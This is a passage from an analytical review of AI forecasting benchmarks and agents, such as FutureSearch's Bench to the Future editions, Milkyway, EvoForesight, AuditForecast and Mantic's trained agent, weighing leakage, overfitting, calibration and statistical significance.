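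Wang and colleagues also say that live ranking can return different results for the same query in different runs. If a developer tests one scaffold in June and its successor in August, the two may get different evidence, which makes the paired comparison less reliable. FABench's archive, which has its own ranking, avoids both problems. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) save the rankings themselves. Every two days, they record what four commercial search services return for open prediction-market questions, and they replay these results once the outcomes are known. Because the evidence is fixed in advance, this method can't test how well an agent chooses its own searches.

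An experiment on BTF-2 gives a rough idea of how much information the ranking leaks. Liptay and colleagues gave four models research summaries that other agents had gathered from the live web in October 2025, before the outcomes existed. They also had each model do its own research through RetroSearch in 2026. The table shows the Brier scores with a simple prompt.

| Model | Supplied research from October 2025 | Own research through RetroSearch |
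|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.163 | 0.165 |

A strong leak should have helped all four models, but only Opus improved much. FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* attributes the improvement to Opus choosing better searches. The ranking therefore probably leaks little to most agents, although the best searcher may also benefit most from a leak. Liptay and colleagues cite as evidence for RetroSearch that agents using it were more accurate than earlier agents with live web access, but leaks would also make agents more accurate.

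### Why each edition replaced the last

The last column of the table gives the smallest true lead that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. It assumes that questions are independent and that the difference between two systems' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is about what Liptay and colleagues' comparison of FutureSearch's system with Opus 4.6 implies.

| Edition | Questions | When the questions were asked | Detectable lead |
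|---|---|---|---|
| First (June 2025) | 299 | Early 2025 | 0.016 |
| BTF-2 (April 2026) | 1,417 | October 2025 | 0.007 |
| BTF-3, initial results (summer 2026) | 1,907 | Spring 2026 | 0.006 |
| BTF-3, after expansion | 2,386 | Spring 2026 | 0.006 |

Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the first edition in *Bench to the Future* and planned from the start to keep adding questions as training data caught up. Within a year, the knowledge cutoffs of most leading models had passed early 2025, so the models might remember the answers. The questions were also easy and correlated, according to an early version of the BTF-2 paper by Liptay and colleagues. Strong systems all score well on easy questions, so those questions do little to separate them. Correlation makes small leads even harder to detect. If the 299 questions came in groups of three that always resolved together, a lead would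 have to be about 0.028 to be detectable.

FutureSearch automated the writing of questions for BTF-2, as described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The process started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. An agent proposed up to seven questions from each text, and a second agent added exact resolution rules. Other agents checked each question's quality, whether it was ambiguous, and whether software could resolve it. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Liptay and colleagues later removed 82 more, including some whose answers people could have known before the question was posed.

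To check whether the questions were diverse, Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare random pairs of questions on the same topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. But these ratings measure overlap in subject matter, and questions about different subjects can still depend on the same event. The set includes 121 questions about Gaza diplomacy. A US government shutdown that autumn may also have delayed many official decisions at once. The smallest detectable lead is therefore probably larger than 0.007.

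Liptay and colleagues say that BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004, but this holds only when the systems compared are very similar. The narrowest interval they report for a difference is about ±0.0045, and the interval for the difference between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is ±0.0095.

Automatic resolution adds some error. An expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' resolutions and found that two were wrong and another two questions should have been annulled. A wrong resolution penalises a confident forecaster more than a cautious one, so tuning on such data slightly favours caution. If the right answer is No but the question was resolved Yes, a forecast of 2% scores 0.96 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64.

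BTF-2 was out of date for the newest models almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use information from after October 2025, so Liptay and colleagues left the model out. BTF-3 moved the questions to late April and May 2026 and added numeric ones. A later expansion of BTF-3 raised the total number of questions but removed some, since the number of numeric questions fell from 392 to 371.

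Training data soon reached the period BTF-3 covers, too. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so FutureSearch tested whether training had given it any outcomes. It gave wrong answers to all five questions about May events, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. A model that could answer 45% of such questions would miss all five only one time in 20, so the test makes broad knowledge of May unlikely but doesn't rule out patchy knowledge. Opus 5 also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals, and its advantage was no greater on questions closer to its training period. FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes but acknowledges that more recent background knowledge may have helped the model research more effectively.

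### An elaborate prompt in two settings

The elaborate prompt mentioned among the prompt studies contains structured forecasting advice that Bosse and colleagues wrote for their own experiments. On BTF-2, Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 with or without the prompt when it did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from supplied research, improved from 0.141 to 0.129 with the prompt. Liptay and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.018 for Gemini's gain, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

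The two comparisons also use different models, because Liptay and colleagues' summary shows only the best score for each combination of prompt and research. They therefore can't show whether prompts matter less once an agent can search. Separating the effect of search from that of the model would require scores for Gemini with the elaborate prompt and its own research, and for Opus with the elaborate prompt and the supplied research.

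The scores do suggest one way the prompt may have helped Gemini. A Brier score is the sum of three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − refinement

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. With 27.3% resolving Yes, uncertainty is 0.273 × 0.727 = 0.198, which is also the score a forecaster would get by answering 27.3% to every question. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and refinement measures how well the forecasts separate the questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. With the simple prompt and supplied research, Gemini's score was 0.198 (uncertainty) + 0.012 (calibration error) − 0.069 (refinement) = 0.141.

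Gemini's calibration error of 0.012 was as large as its gain from the elaborate prompt. For Opus doing its own research, the error was only 0.005, so there was less to correct. If the elaborate prompt's advice mainly improved Gemini's calibration, Platt scaling might have achieved much the same result. Publishing the three terms for Gemini with the elaborate prompt would show whether the gain came mainly from calibration.

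The prompt had also been used on these questions before. If Bosse and colleagues chose its wording before the questions resolved in January 2026, the outcomes cannot have influenced it. If they revised it afterwards, Gemini's gain may include a selection effect.

### The same models in two scaffolds

FutureSearch used BTF-3 to compare its own scaffold with the vendors' agent software kits, as mentioned in the first section, keeping the model, prompt and questions the same. It also tested Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort.

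| Model and reasoning effort | Effect of the vendor's kit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.009 better | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | no significant change | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 0.007 worse | 0.04 |

GPT-5.5's gain is too large to be noise, but the kit cost about four times as much per forecast as FutureSearch's scaffold. FutureSearch attributes the differences between scaffolds to details such as how many steps an agent may take and whether it can run several searches at once, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. A fairer test would give FutureSearch's scaffold the same budget, for example by averaging four of its runs.

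The result for Opus at maximum effort is weaker evidence, because a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. FutureSearch traced the loss to questions forecast 60 days ahead, on which the kit had a Brier score of 0.154, compared with 0.143 to 0.145 for FutureSearch's own scaffold (p = 0.03). The two tied on questions forecast 30 days ahead. If FutureSearch split the results by time horizon only after seeing the overall loss, this pattern needs to be tested on new questions.

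The kit did slightly better than FutureSearch's scaffold on 51% of the questions, but it lost on average because its worst misses were larger. This could happen if an agent stopped searching too early on a few difficult questions and submitted a confident answer. The largest misses would be a better guide to fixing the kit than the average score, although a fix based on a handful of questions could easily overfit to them.

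### FutureSearch's system and a simple average

FutureSearch used BTF-2 to develop its own forecasting system. Liptay and colleagues list several methods that improved accuracy: averaging repeated runs, showing agents the forecasts for related questions, asking a broader version of the question first, correcting biases in the written reasoning, and using past results to recalibrate forecasts. They compared the finished system with single agents and with a plain average of four runs, two from Opus 4.6 and one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

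| Forecaster, on 1,367 questions | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 | $1.68 |
| Average of four runs | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 | $1.64 |
| Opus 4.6 agent | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 | $0.55 |

(The cost of the average is the sum of its four runs.)

FutureSearch's system beat the Opus agent by 0.011 in average Brier score, with a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.017. One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new nationwide strike. Opus gave 72% after taking a union leader's threats at face value, while FutureSearch's system gave 30%, partly because negotiations were making progress. No new strike took place, so the system's Brier score on that question was better by 0.43. About 35 wins of this size would produce the entire lead if the two tied on every other question.

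Averaging alone accounts for nearly half of the lead. On any question, the Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts, so the average forecast cannot score worse than its members do on average. The four runs had a mean score of 0.138, and their disagreements brought the score of the averaged forecast down to 0.125. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* reports that the second Opus run scored exactly the same as the first, which shows that averaging can help even when no member is better than another.

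FutureSearch's tuned system cost about the same as the plain average and beat it by a further 0.007. Both had a refinement of 0.081, so the tuned system was no better at separating Yes from No. Nearly all of its advantage came from calibration, and such gains can depend on the questions used to fit the correction. AIA Forecaster kept only about half of its gain from Platt scaling when the correction was fitted on other questions.

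In the early version of their paper, Liptay and colleagues wrote that the system had no explicit calibration step, even though they listed recalibration among the methods that improved accuracy. In the later version, they dropped the claim that there was no such step and added that the system's better accuracy and calibration may reflect overfitting to BTF-2. They do not say which past results the recalibration used. Good calibration on BTF-2 would be real evidence of skill if those results came from other questions, but the test would be partly circular if they came from BTF-2 itself.

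Some of the 0.007 could also come from luck in choosing among versions. The 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.011 implies a standard error of about 0.0023. If FutureSearch had picked the highest-scoring of 16 equally good versions, with independent errors of that size, the winner would appear about 0.004 better than the rest. The gap would be smaller if the versions made similar errors. But FutureSearch has not said how many versions it tried.

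### Three leads that do not form a trend

FutureSearch's lead over the best single-model agent appears to have halved between BTF-2 and the latest BTF-3 results.

| Test | FutureSearch's system | Best single-model agent listed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | 0.119 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.011 |
| BTF-3, initial results | 0.122 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.010 |
| BTF-3, after expansion | 0.116 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.005 |

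FutureSearch's system was compared with a different model each time, so these leads do not show that scaffolds are becoming less useful. In the latest results, its lead over Opus 4.8 is 0.016, larger than in the initial BTF-3 results. Opus 5 is 0.011 ahead of Opus 4.8, so one new model brought as large a gain as FutureSearch's entire system did on BTF-2.

FutureSearch's system also changed and now includes runs from Opus 5, so its improvement reflects the better model as well as any improvement in the scaffold. Its remaining lead of 0.005 is about what averaging added on BTF-2, so averaging alone could account for much of it.

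FutureSearch left the newest models at maximum effort out of the initial BTF-3 results because they cost more than $3 per forecast and a full run would have cost over $6,000. The lead of 0.010 was therefore over the best agent it had tested, not necessarily the best available. To find out whether the scaffold's value is shrinking, FutureSearch would have to run one unchanged version of the scaffold with several models on the same questions.

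### How numeric questions affect the ranking

The BTF-2 score covers only yes-or-no questions, while the BTF-3 total also includes numeric ones, for which an agent submits a probability distribution. FutureSearch scores each distribution with the ranked probability score, which works like an average of Brier scores for many yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation will be below 2%, below 2.1% and so on. In the latest total, each numeric question counts three times as much as a yes-or-no question.

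The last column of the table shows approximately what the totals would be if every question counted equally.

| Agent | Yes-or-no | Numeric | Published total | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.137 | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.136 |
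| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.136 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.138 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on yes-or-no questions but third on numeric ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranks fourth on yes-or-no questions and seventh on numeric ones. Under equal weights, Muse would tie with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of trailing it, and Opus 4.8's lead over Astra would grow from 0.003 to 0.005. FutureSearch's system comes first in every column, so the weighting does not explain its lead over Opus 5.

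The triple weight is reasonable. The published intervals for FutureSearch's system imply that its score varies about half as much between numeric questions as between yes-or-no questions, so the most precise combined average would weight a numeric question about 3.6 times as heavily as a yes-or-no question. But the weights make it harder to compare totals over time. If FutureSearch used the same triple weight in its initial results, numeric questions made up 44% of the total then and 36% after the expansion. An agent that is better at numeric questions would then get a worse total after the expansion even if its accuracy on both kinds stayed the same.

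The table also doesn't compare the models on equal terms, because FutureSearch ran the Claude models at extra-high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra at low and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium.

### Held-out questions and live results

Neither the BTF-2 paper nor FutureSearch's account of tuning on BTF-3 describes any questions held out from tuning. FutureSearch has published the BTF-2 questions with their outcomes and its system's forecasts, but the dataset has no column that separates tuning questions from test questions. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses during development, and says it therefore treats live tournaments as the real test.

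When BTF-3 first appeared, its questions were new to any system tuned on BTF-2, so they could have served as a held-out test. Running the old system on them unchanged would have shown how much of its 0.007 lead over a plain average carried over, but FutureSearch does not appear to have published this result. The company could still run a similar test within BTF-3, whose August batch has about 600 questions. If it froze a version of its system before that batch arrived, tuning could not have inflated that version's lead on the August questions.

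BTF-3 is expensive to run, which gives some protection against overfitting. Running a single agent once on 1,907 questions costs around $2,000, so testing 100 versions would cost about $200,000. The Metaculus optimizer, by contrast, could test 100 prompts cheaply because each needed only 112 short answers. A team could save money by testing on part of BTF-3, but a smaller sample would increase the selection effect.

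The live bot is close to the system FutureSearch tests on BTF-3, apart from changes needed to run it as a product. It was first of 163 bots in Metaculus's Summer 2026 tournament when FutureSearch described its tuning process. In FutureSearch's latest standings, it is second of 284, with 5,784 points to the leader's 5,803. Luck on a few questions could easily produce a 19-point gap, so the drop to second is not evidence that the bot got worse.

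FutureSearch has also entered 13 rounds of MiniBench, Metaculus's two-week contest for bots. From June to November 2026, it placed 2nd, 1st, 1st, 2nd, 6th, 10th, 4th, 1st, 5th, 7th, 17th, 14th and 15th. The number of entrants grew from 111 to 561 over those rounds, which explains much of the fall in its rank. A bot that always finished exactly at the top 2.5% mark would have come about third in the first round and 14th in the last. FutureSearch's bot finished in the top 6% every time.

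FutureSearch ranked first on BTF-3 but not on ForecastBench, which uses different questions. Its best ForecastBench entry had an index of 67.6 and ranked 19th of 506 in November. It later dropped to 66.9 and 32nd of 588, while the leading entry scored 69.3. That gap corresponds to about 0.015 in Brier score, three times FutureSearch's latest lead over Opus 5 on BTF-3. The leader was the best of hundreds of entries, so luck probably inflated its score. Some rivals may also have fitted their systems to ForecastBench's recurring templates or made better use of market prices.

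These live results are good evidence that the whole system forecasts well when nothing can leak. They are much weaker evidence that tuning helped, because FutureSearch reports no live results for an untuned version. A simple agent built on the same model might have done nearly as well. In the MiniBench round that began on 5 October, "metac-agent-gemini-3-8-flash", apparently one of Metaculus's own bots, won, and FutureSearch came seventh. A single two-week round proves little, but entering a plain Opus 5 agent alongside the tuned system for a full season would directly test whether tuning helps.

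FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the results, since it builds the benchmark, competes on it and sells forecasts from the system it enters. Liptay and colleagues declared no competing interests in the BTF-2 paper, although all five worked at the company. FutureSearch also decides which questions to remove, how to weight them and how much effort each rival may use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes the BTF-3 scores from FutureSearch's own page, so its listing is not an independent check. The listing also omits FutureSearch's combined system. Others can run their own agents on the public questions, but need FutureSearch's permission to use RetroSearch.

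Averaging repeated runs is the clearest case of skill that carries over (a), because it improves on the typical run however the questions resolve. GPT-5.5's gain from its vendor's kit is too large to be explained by selection on noise (d), and the results for Opus 4.8 suggest that the gain is limited to certain models (b). FutureSearch's remaining lead on BTF-2 came mostly from calibration, which could be general skill (a), a fit to that set of questions (c) or partly luck (d). Given the live results, leakage (c) is unlikely to explain the system's overall accuracy, but those results do not show which of its tuned parts helped.

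## Forecasting agents that learn from resolved questions

FutureSearch's developers studied the results and changed their system by hand. Other systems tune themselves by storing lessons from their own forecasts or by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Levy's genetic algorithm also tuned automatically, but it changed only the prompts. An automatic process can make thousands of small changes, so counting the versions tried no longer gives a useful estimate of the selection effect. The gain has to be measured on questions whose outcomes the system could not have learned from, which makes the order in which questions resolve very important.

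### Notes revised while a question is open

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, describe Milkyway, an agent that forecasts the same question on several days and learns from the differences between its own attempts:

1. The agent researches the question and forecasts. The scaffold records the forecast, the reasons for and against, the sources and any open concerns in a fixed format.
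2. On a later day, the agent does this again.
3. A language model acting as editor compares the records and looks for something an earlier attempt missed, such as a source it should have checked.
4. The editor writes this down as short guidance on which factors to track, which evidence to seek, or when to stay unsure. It can add at most two entries at a time, and it may not store forecasts or facts.
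5. The agent receives the guidance the next time it forecasts that question.

This loop does not use outcomes, so the guidance cannot be overfitted to them. Wei and colleagues also describe a check made after the question resolves, but they did not measure whether the lessons help with other questions.

One question was about travel into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct value was 4.48. Four days before resolution, the agent read the wrong statistic and answered 35.20. Its next three answers were 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24, while two versions without this kind of guidance ended at about 27. According to Wei and colleagues' schedule, the agent first received guidance on the third day, after it had already moved from 35.20 to 5.46. The guidance can therefore only have helped it stay near the lower value, although they present the case as an example of the guidance working.

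### Rivals frozen before the scored period

Wei and colleagues tested Milkyway on 216 questions from FutureWorld, a live benchmark that releases 50 a day. The questions resolved from 2 to 6 May 2026. Three rival methods (ACE, Agent KB and MemEvolve) store lessons that an agent can reuse on other questions. Wei and colleagues let these methods learn from questions that resolved in the five days before the scored period, then let them use their stored lessons but not add to them.

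If the agent were not frozen, its forecasts for 6 May could draw on outcomes from 2 May. That would be legitimate in everyday use, but the score would average over several versions of the agent, and some of the agent's gain could come from recent outcomes that hint at the answers to related questions.

Wei and colleagues also ran the two agents underlying the rival agents without the add-ons, so comparing the results with and without them provides a simple test of learning from resolved questions. The table includes a second benchmark, FutureX, a live weekly benchmark on which the rival agents learned from the previous week. All these agents used GPT-5.4, and scores run from 0 to 100.

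| Agent and learning method | FutureWorld, without → with learning | FutureX, without → with learning |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents with ACE | 55.3 → 59.8 | 46.1 → 52.4 |
| smolagents with Agent KB | 55.3 → 60.4 | 46.1 → 53.0 |
| Flash-Searcher with MemEvolve | 61.6 → 60.8 | 51.6 → 53.8 |

Learning helped the weaker agent on both benchmarks but did little for the stronger one. Wei and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these scores. If the difference between two agents has a standard deviation of 35 points per question, which is plausible when many answers score 0 or 100, the 95% interval on 216 questions is about ±4.7 points. The two FutureWorld gains for smolagents are therefore of borderline statistical significance on their own, though the FutureX results are in the same direction.

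Milkyway scored 69.1 on FutureWorld, 8.2 points more than the best frozen rival. It led MiroFlow, an agent that doesn't learn, by only 2.8 points, which is well within the noise. It is also unclear how much Milkyway's guidance contributed to either lead. According to the main text, Milkyway forecast every question three times, but an appendix lists only one forecast, made the day before resolution, for the questions from 2 to 4 May, which were more than half of the 216. If Milkyway forecast those questions only once, it had no guidance to use on them.

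A smaller experiment isolates the guidance. Wei and colleagues ran the same agent with and without it on four consecutive days.

| Model and resolution date | Questions | First forecast, without / with guidance | Last forecast, without / with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 49.6 / 44.0 | 50.4 / 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 53.0 / 50.0 | 60.8 / 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 56.5 / 55.5 | 60.2 / 68.5 |
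| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 60.5 / 55.0 | 65.0 / 70.5 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that the improvement from first to last forecast was 9 to 13 points larger with guidance. The two versions were identical at the first forecast, because no guidance existed yet, but the one that later received guidance happened to start lower all four times. Comparing only the last forecasts reduces the average advantage from 10.6 to 6.9 points.

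The noise is large even compared with that. When Wei and colleagues ran the version without guidance four times in one day, on the same evidence, it scored 54, 40, 33 and 53. The other versions also dipped in the middle runs, so part of this variation cancels out when the versions are compared. Still, three of the four tests in the table use the same 28 questions. The guidance may well help, but these tests are too small to show how much.

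### EvoForesight's weights and skills

Milkyway leaves the model itself unchanged. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoForesight, which learns both by training its model's weights and by adding to a library of written skills. Every day, it reads news from 125 websites and writes questions that resolve the next day.

EvoForesight separates searching from forecasting to stop outcomes from leaking into training through search. One team of agents searches while the question is open and saves the evidence. A second team forecasts from the saved evidence alone, so it can repeat its forecasts during later training without access to the outcome.

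Chen and colleagues trained the second team in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely. A forecast earned 1 if its most likely option was correct and 0 otherwise. This is not a proper score, because a correct forecast earns the same at 51% as at 99%. The other was to train on examples of successful forecasts, some of which will have succeeded by luck. For the small model GLM-4.7-Flash, two rounds of this second method improved the Brier score from 0.651 to 0.636 and then 0.630. (These scores add up the squared errors for all options, so a constant 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.)

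A language model builds the skill library by reviewing the saved searches without seeing the outcome and extracting useful steps and recurring mistakes. Hiding the outcome prevents a lucky result from making a poor search look good. The library stores each lesson at four levels, from the exact procedure to a general principle, so that an agent can use part of it on an unfamiliar question.

The Brier score improved from 0.135 without skills to 0.128, 0.123 and 0.122 with libraries built from 88, 186 and 262 saved attempts. The last step, only 0.001, would be too small to detect on a few hundred questions, though Chen and colleagues present the improvement as steady. The total gain of 0.013 would be about two standard errors on 250 questions if forecasts varied as much as they did under most of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts.

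The results by question type are more encouraging. On questions built from fixed templates, the skills cut the number of searches and other tool calls by 44% with no loss of accuracy. On freely written questions from less familiar areas, the average percentage error of numerical forecasts fell from 3.40% to 2.31%. A gain this large on freely written questions suggests that EvoForesight learned more than the templates.

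Chen and colleagues then compared the finished system with other scaffolds on new questions that were still open. It had the highest rating with each of four models, but its lead over the best rival ranged from 10.7 points with Qwen3.8-Max to 0.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rating of 60 means winning about 60% of comparisons with an average system. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the set had 256 multiple-choice questions in addition to the numerical ones. A half-point lead on a set of that size means little. The comparison also tests the whole scaffold, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from learning.

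FutureX tests EvoForesight on questions written by others. A version using GLM-5.1 came first in three consecutive rankings in August and September 2026, then lost the lead in the fourth. Each ranking pools results from several recent weeks, so neighbouring rankings share data, and the three first places are much weaker evidence than three independent wins would be.

Chen and colleagues also report an improvement in rating of up to 195%. The figure seems to compare EvoForesight's 1.15 with the runner-up's 0.39 in the first ranking. But zero on this scale is arbitrary, so adding 1 to every rating would change the figure to 55% without changing any forecast. The two systems' average scores were 53.6 and 51.7.

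### A structured scaffold designed by hand

A developer can also write down a forecasting procedure instead of having the system learn one. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent called AuditForecast. The agent first looks for a suitable statistical model and calculates a base probability. It then searches for factors that the model leaves out, checks that they do not overlap, and assigns each one a multiplier for the odds.

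One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They stood at $296.71, and a standard model of daily price movements gave a 23.6% chance, or odds of 0.308. The agent multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to hold above $300, and by 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback. This gave odds of 0.229, or a 19% chance. Three research agents that weighed similar evidence in prose gave 43%, 45% and 75%. The shares closed below $300.

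Cao and colleagues tested the scaffold live in April and May 2026. The table compares its Brier scores with those of an ordinary search agent using the same model and those of the market price at the time of the forecast.

| Model and source | Questions | Search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 562 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 220 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
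| GPT-5.4, FutureX | 49 | 0.127 | 0.092 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 391 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 251 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, FutureX | 67 | 0.167 | 0.132 | |

AuditForecast also improved GPT-5.4-mini on all three sources. For GPT-5.4, the average gain over all 831 questions was 0.014. With a standard deviation of 0.11 per question, that would be 3.7 standard errors if the questions were independent. But all resolved within a week of the forecast and many were about share prices, so they were not independent. On 22 April, for example, news of a ceasefire with Iran lifted the whole market. If the questions came in groups of five that moved together, the gain would be only 1.7 standard errors.

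The gain also varies by subject. For GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, it was 0.034 on cryptocurrency questions but only 0.002 on sports questions. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the extra factors only improved this to 0.094. Much of AuditForecast's advantage therefore seems to come from using a statistical model where a good one exists.

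Cao and colleagues removed or replaced individual steps, such as the check for overlapping factors, and the Brier score got worse by 0.004 to 0.006 each time. With the same standard deviation, the standard error for this test's 37 events would be 0.018, so these changes are too small to show which steps matter.

### Mantic's training on generated questions

The forecasting company Mantic trained an agent at a much larger scale. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how Mantic used reinforcement learning on Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small. In an earlier project, which Mantic described in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the model only made predictions from research that other agents had done. The new agent learns both to do the research and to make the predictions.

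Mantic had too few public questions to train its agent on. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, low-quality questions, and questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices. The company therefore used language models to write 45,000 questions from news articles. Most were about quantities, such as how many ships Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf. Mantic also keeps its own dated databases, including every past revision of Wikipedia, so that the agent's searches return only what was available at the time of the forecast.

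Thinking Machines calls forecasting a noisy optimization problem because a worse forecast often earns a higher score. In a simulation with 250 random outcomes, an overconfident forecast beat a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, even though the calibrated forecast was far better on average. Training that rewards a model on each outcome can therefore push it towards overconfidence for long stretches.

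For example, if a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 90% gets a natural-log score 0.25 higher than a forecast of 70% when the event happens, and 1.10 lower when it doesn't. The overconfident forecast scores higher 70% of the time but 0.15 lower on average.

Mantic reduces this noise by mixing two rewards. The first is the log score on the actual outcome. The second is an expected log score like the one in the Metaculus optimizer, but it uses a reference forecast from several leading models in Mantic's scaffold instead of the community prediction. If the reference forecast in the example is 70%, the second reward scores the calibrated forecast 0.15 higher whatever the outcome. Giving the two rewards equal weight would halve the random variation.

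The drawback is a possible bias towards the reference's mistakes. If the reference is 85%, the second reward is 0.05 higher for the 90% forecast than for the calibrated one. But the outcome still counts, unlike in the Metaculus optimizer, so the equal mix would be 0.05 higher on average for the calibrated forecast.

Mantic tested the agent on 200 held-out numerical questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and its own platform, all with forecast dates after the model's knowledge cutoff of 15 September 2026. The trained agent was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and cost a fifteenth as much per forecast. During training, scores rose on both held-out generated questions and public ones, so the agent learned more than patterns specific to Mantic's generated questions.

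The training pool included questions that resolved before the cutoff, such as the one about ships, which ran to 30 June. The model may have already known some of those answers, in which case training could have rewarded recall. The late test dates matter because recall would not help on those questions.

Two hundred questions are too few to establish that two agents are equally good. If the difference between their log scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 per question, the interval on the average difference is ±0.07, equivalent to one agent putting about 7% more or less probability on the outcome than the other. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a trained forecaster on 1,265 held-out Polymarket questions, and the interval around its Brier score still ran from 0.178 to 0.203.

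### How far the test questions were from the training questions

The systems differ in how demanding their tests were.

| System | Time order | Shared topics | Source of test questions | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rivals of Milkyway | Learning stops just before the test | Likely | Same benchmark | 216 |
| Milkyway's guidance | Learns while the question is open | Same question | Same question | 28 to 35 per test |
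| EvoForesight | Live test after learning | Likely | Its own generator, and FutureX | About 256, plus numerical questions |
| AuditForecast | Live test, no automatic learning | Not applicable | Two markets and FutureX | 831 and 709 |
| Mantic | Test after the model's cutoff | Possible | Public platforms and its own | 200 |

The frozen rivals were tested so soon after they stopped learning that the same news stories and data series could appear in both the questions they learned from and the test questions. FutureWorld scales the error of a numerical answer by how much the same series has recently varied, so its numerical questions come from regularly updated series, and many probably recur. Learning which web page lists a value, for example, would then help in May but not after the questions change. Nobody has tested these agents a month after they stopped learning.

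EvoForesight uses questions that resolve the next day, which allows quick learning but doesn't show whether the learned skills help with events months away. AuditForecast's live test has the same limit, because all of its questions resolved within a week. Entering EvoForesight on FutureX with and without its learned skills would show whether learning contributed to its rank.

The strongest feature of Mantic's test is that its questions came from a different source than the training questions. But a knowledge cutoff alone does not strictly separate training from testing in time, because some training questions may have resolved after the test forecasts began. All 200 test questions were numerical and the test was a backtest, so it did not measure performance on yes-or-no questions or in live forecasting.

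For smolagents, the frozen agents' gains on later questions are evidence against selection on noise (d), but Flash-Searcher's mixed result suggests that only some agents benefit (b). Noise could still explain much of the measured benefit of Milkyway's guidance. AuditForecast's live gains cannot come from leaked outcomes (c) and look like skill on questions that suit a statistical model (b). Mantic's gains on public questions are the best evidence here that automatic tuning can produce skill that carries over to another source (a), at least for numerical questions.

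## Tuned bots and fixed-prompt bots in live Metaculus tournaments

Mantic tested its trained agent on past questions, while Metaculus has run live tournaments for bots since 2024, at first as AI Benchmarking and since February 2026 as FutureEval. Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots, which run different models on nearly the same simple prompt. These bots serve as a control because they forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots that outside developers have tuned.

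### How a season works

A season has roughly 300 to 420 scored questions. Metaculus releases one every two hours, day and night, and bots have up to two hours to answer it. The Spring 2026 questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, as Wilson and Bash explain.

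Metaculus scores each forecast with the peer score at the moment the question closes, then ranks the bots by their total. As a result, neither a bot that got lucky on a handful of questions nor a good bot that misses many questions can win. Metaculus can give less weight to questions whose outcomes are likely to be related.

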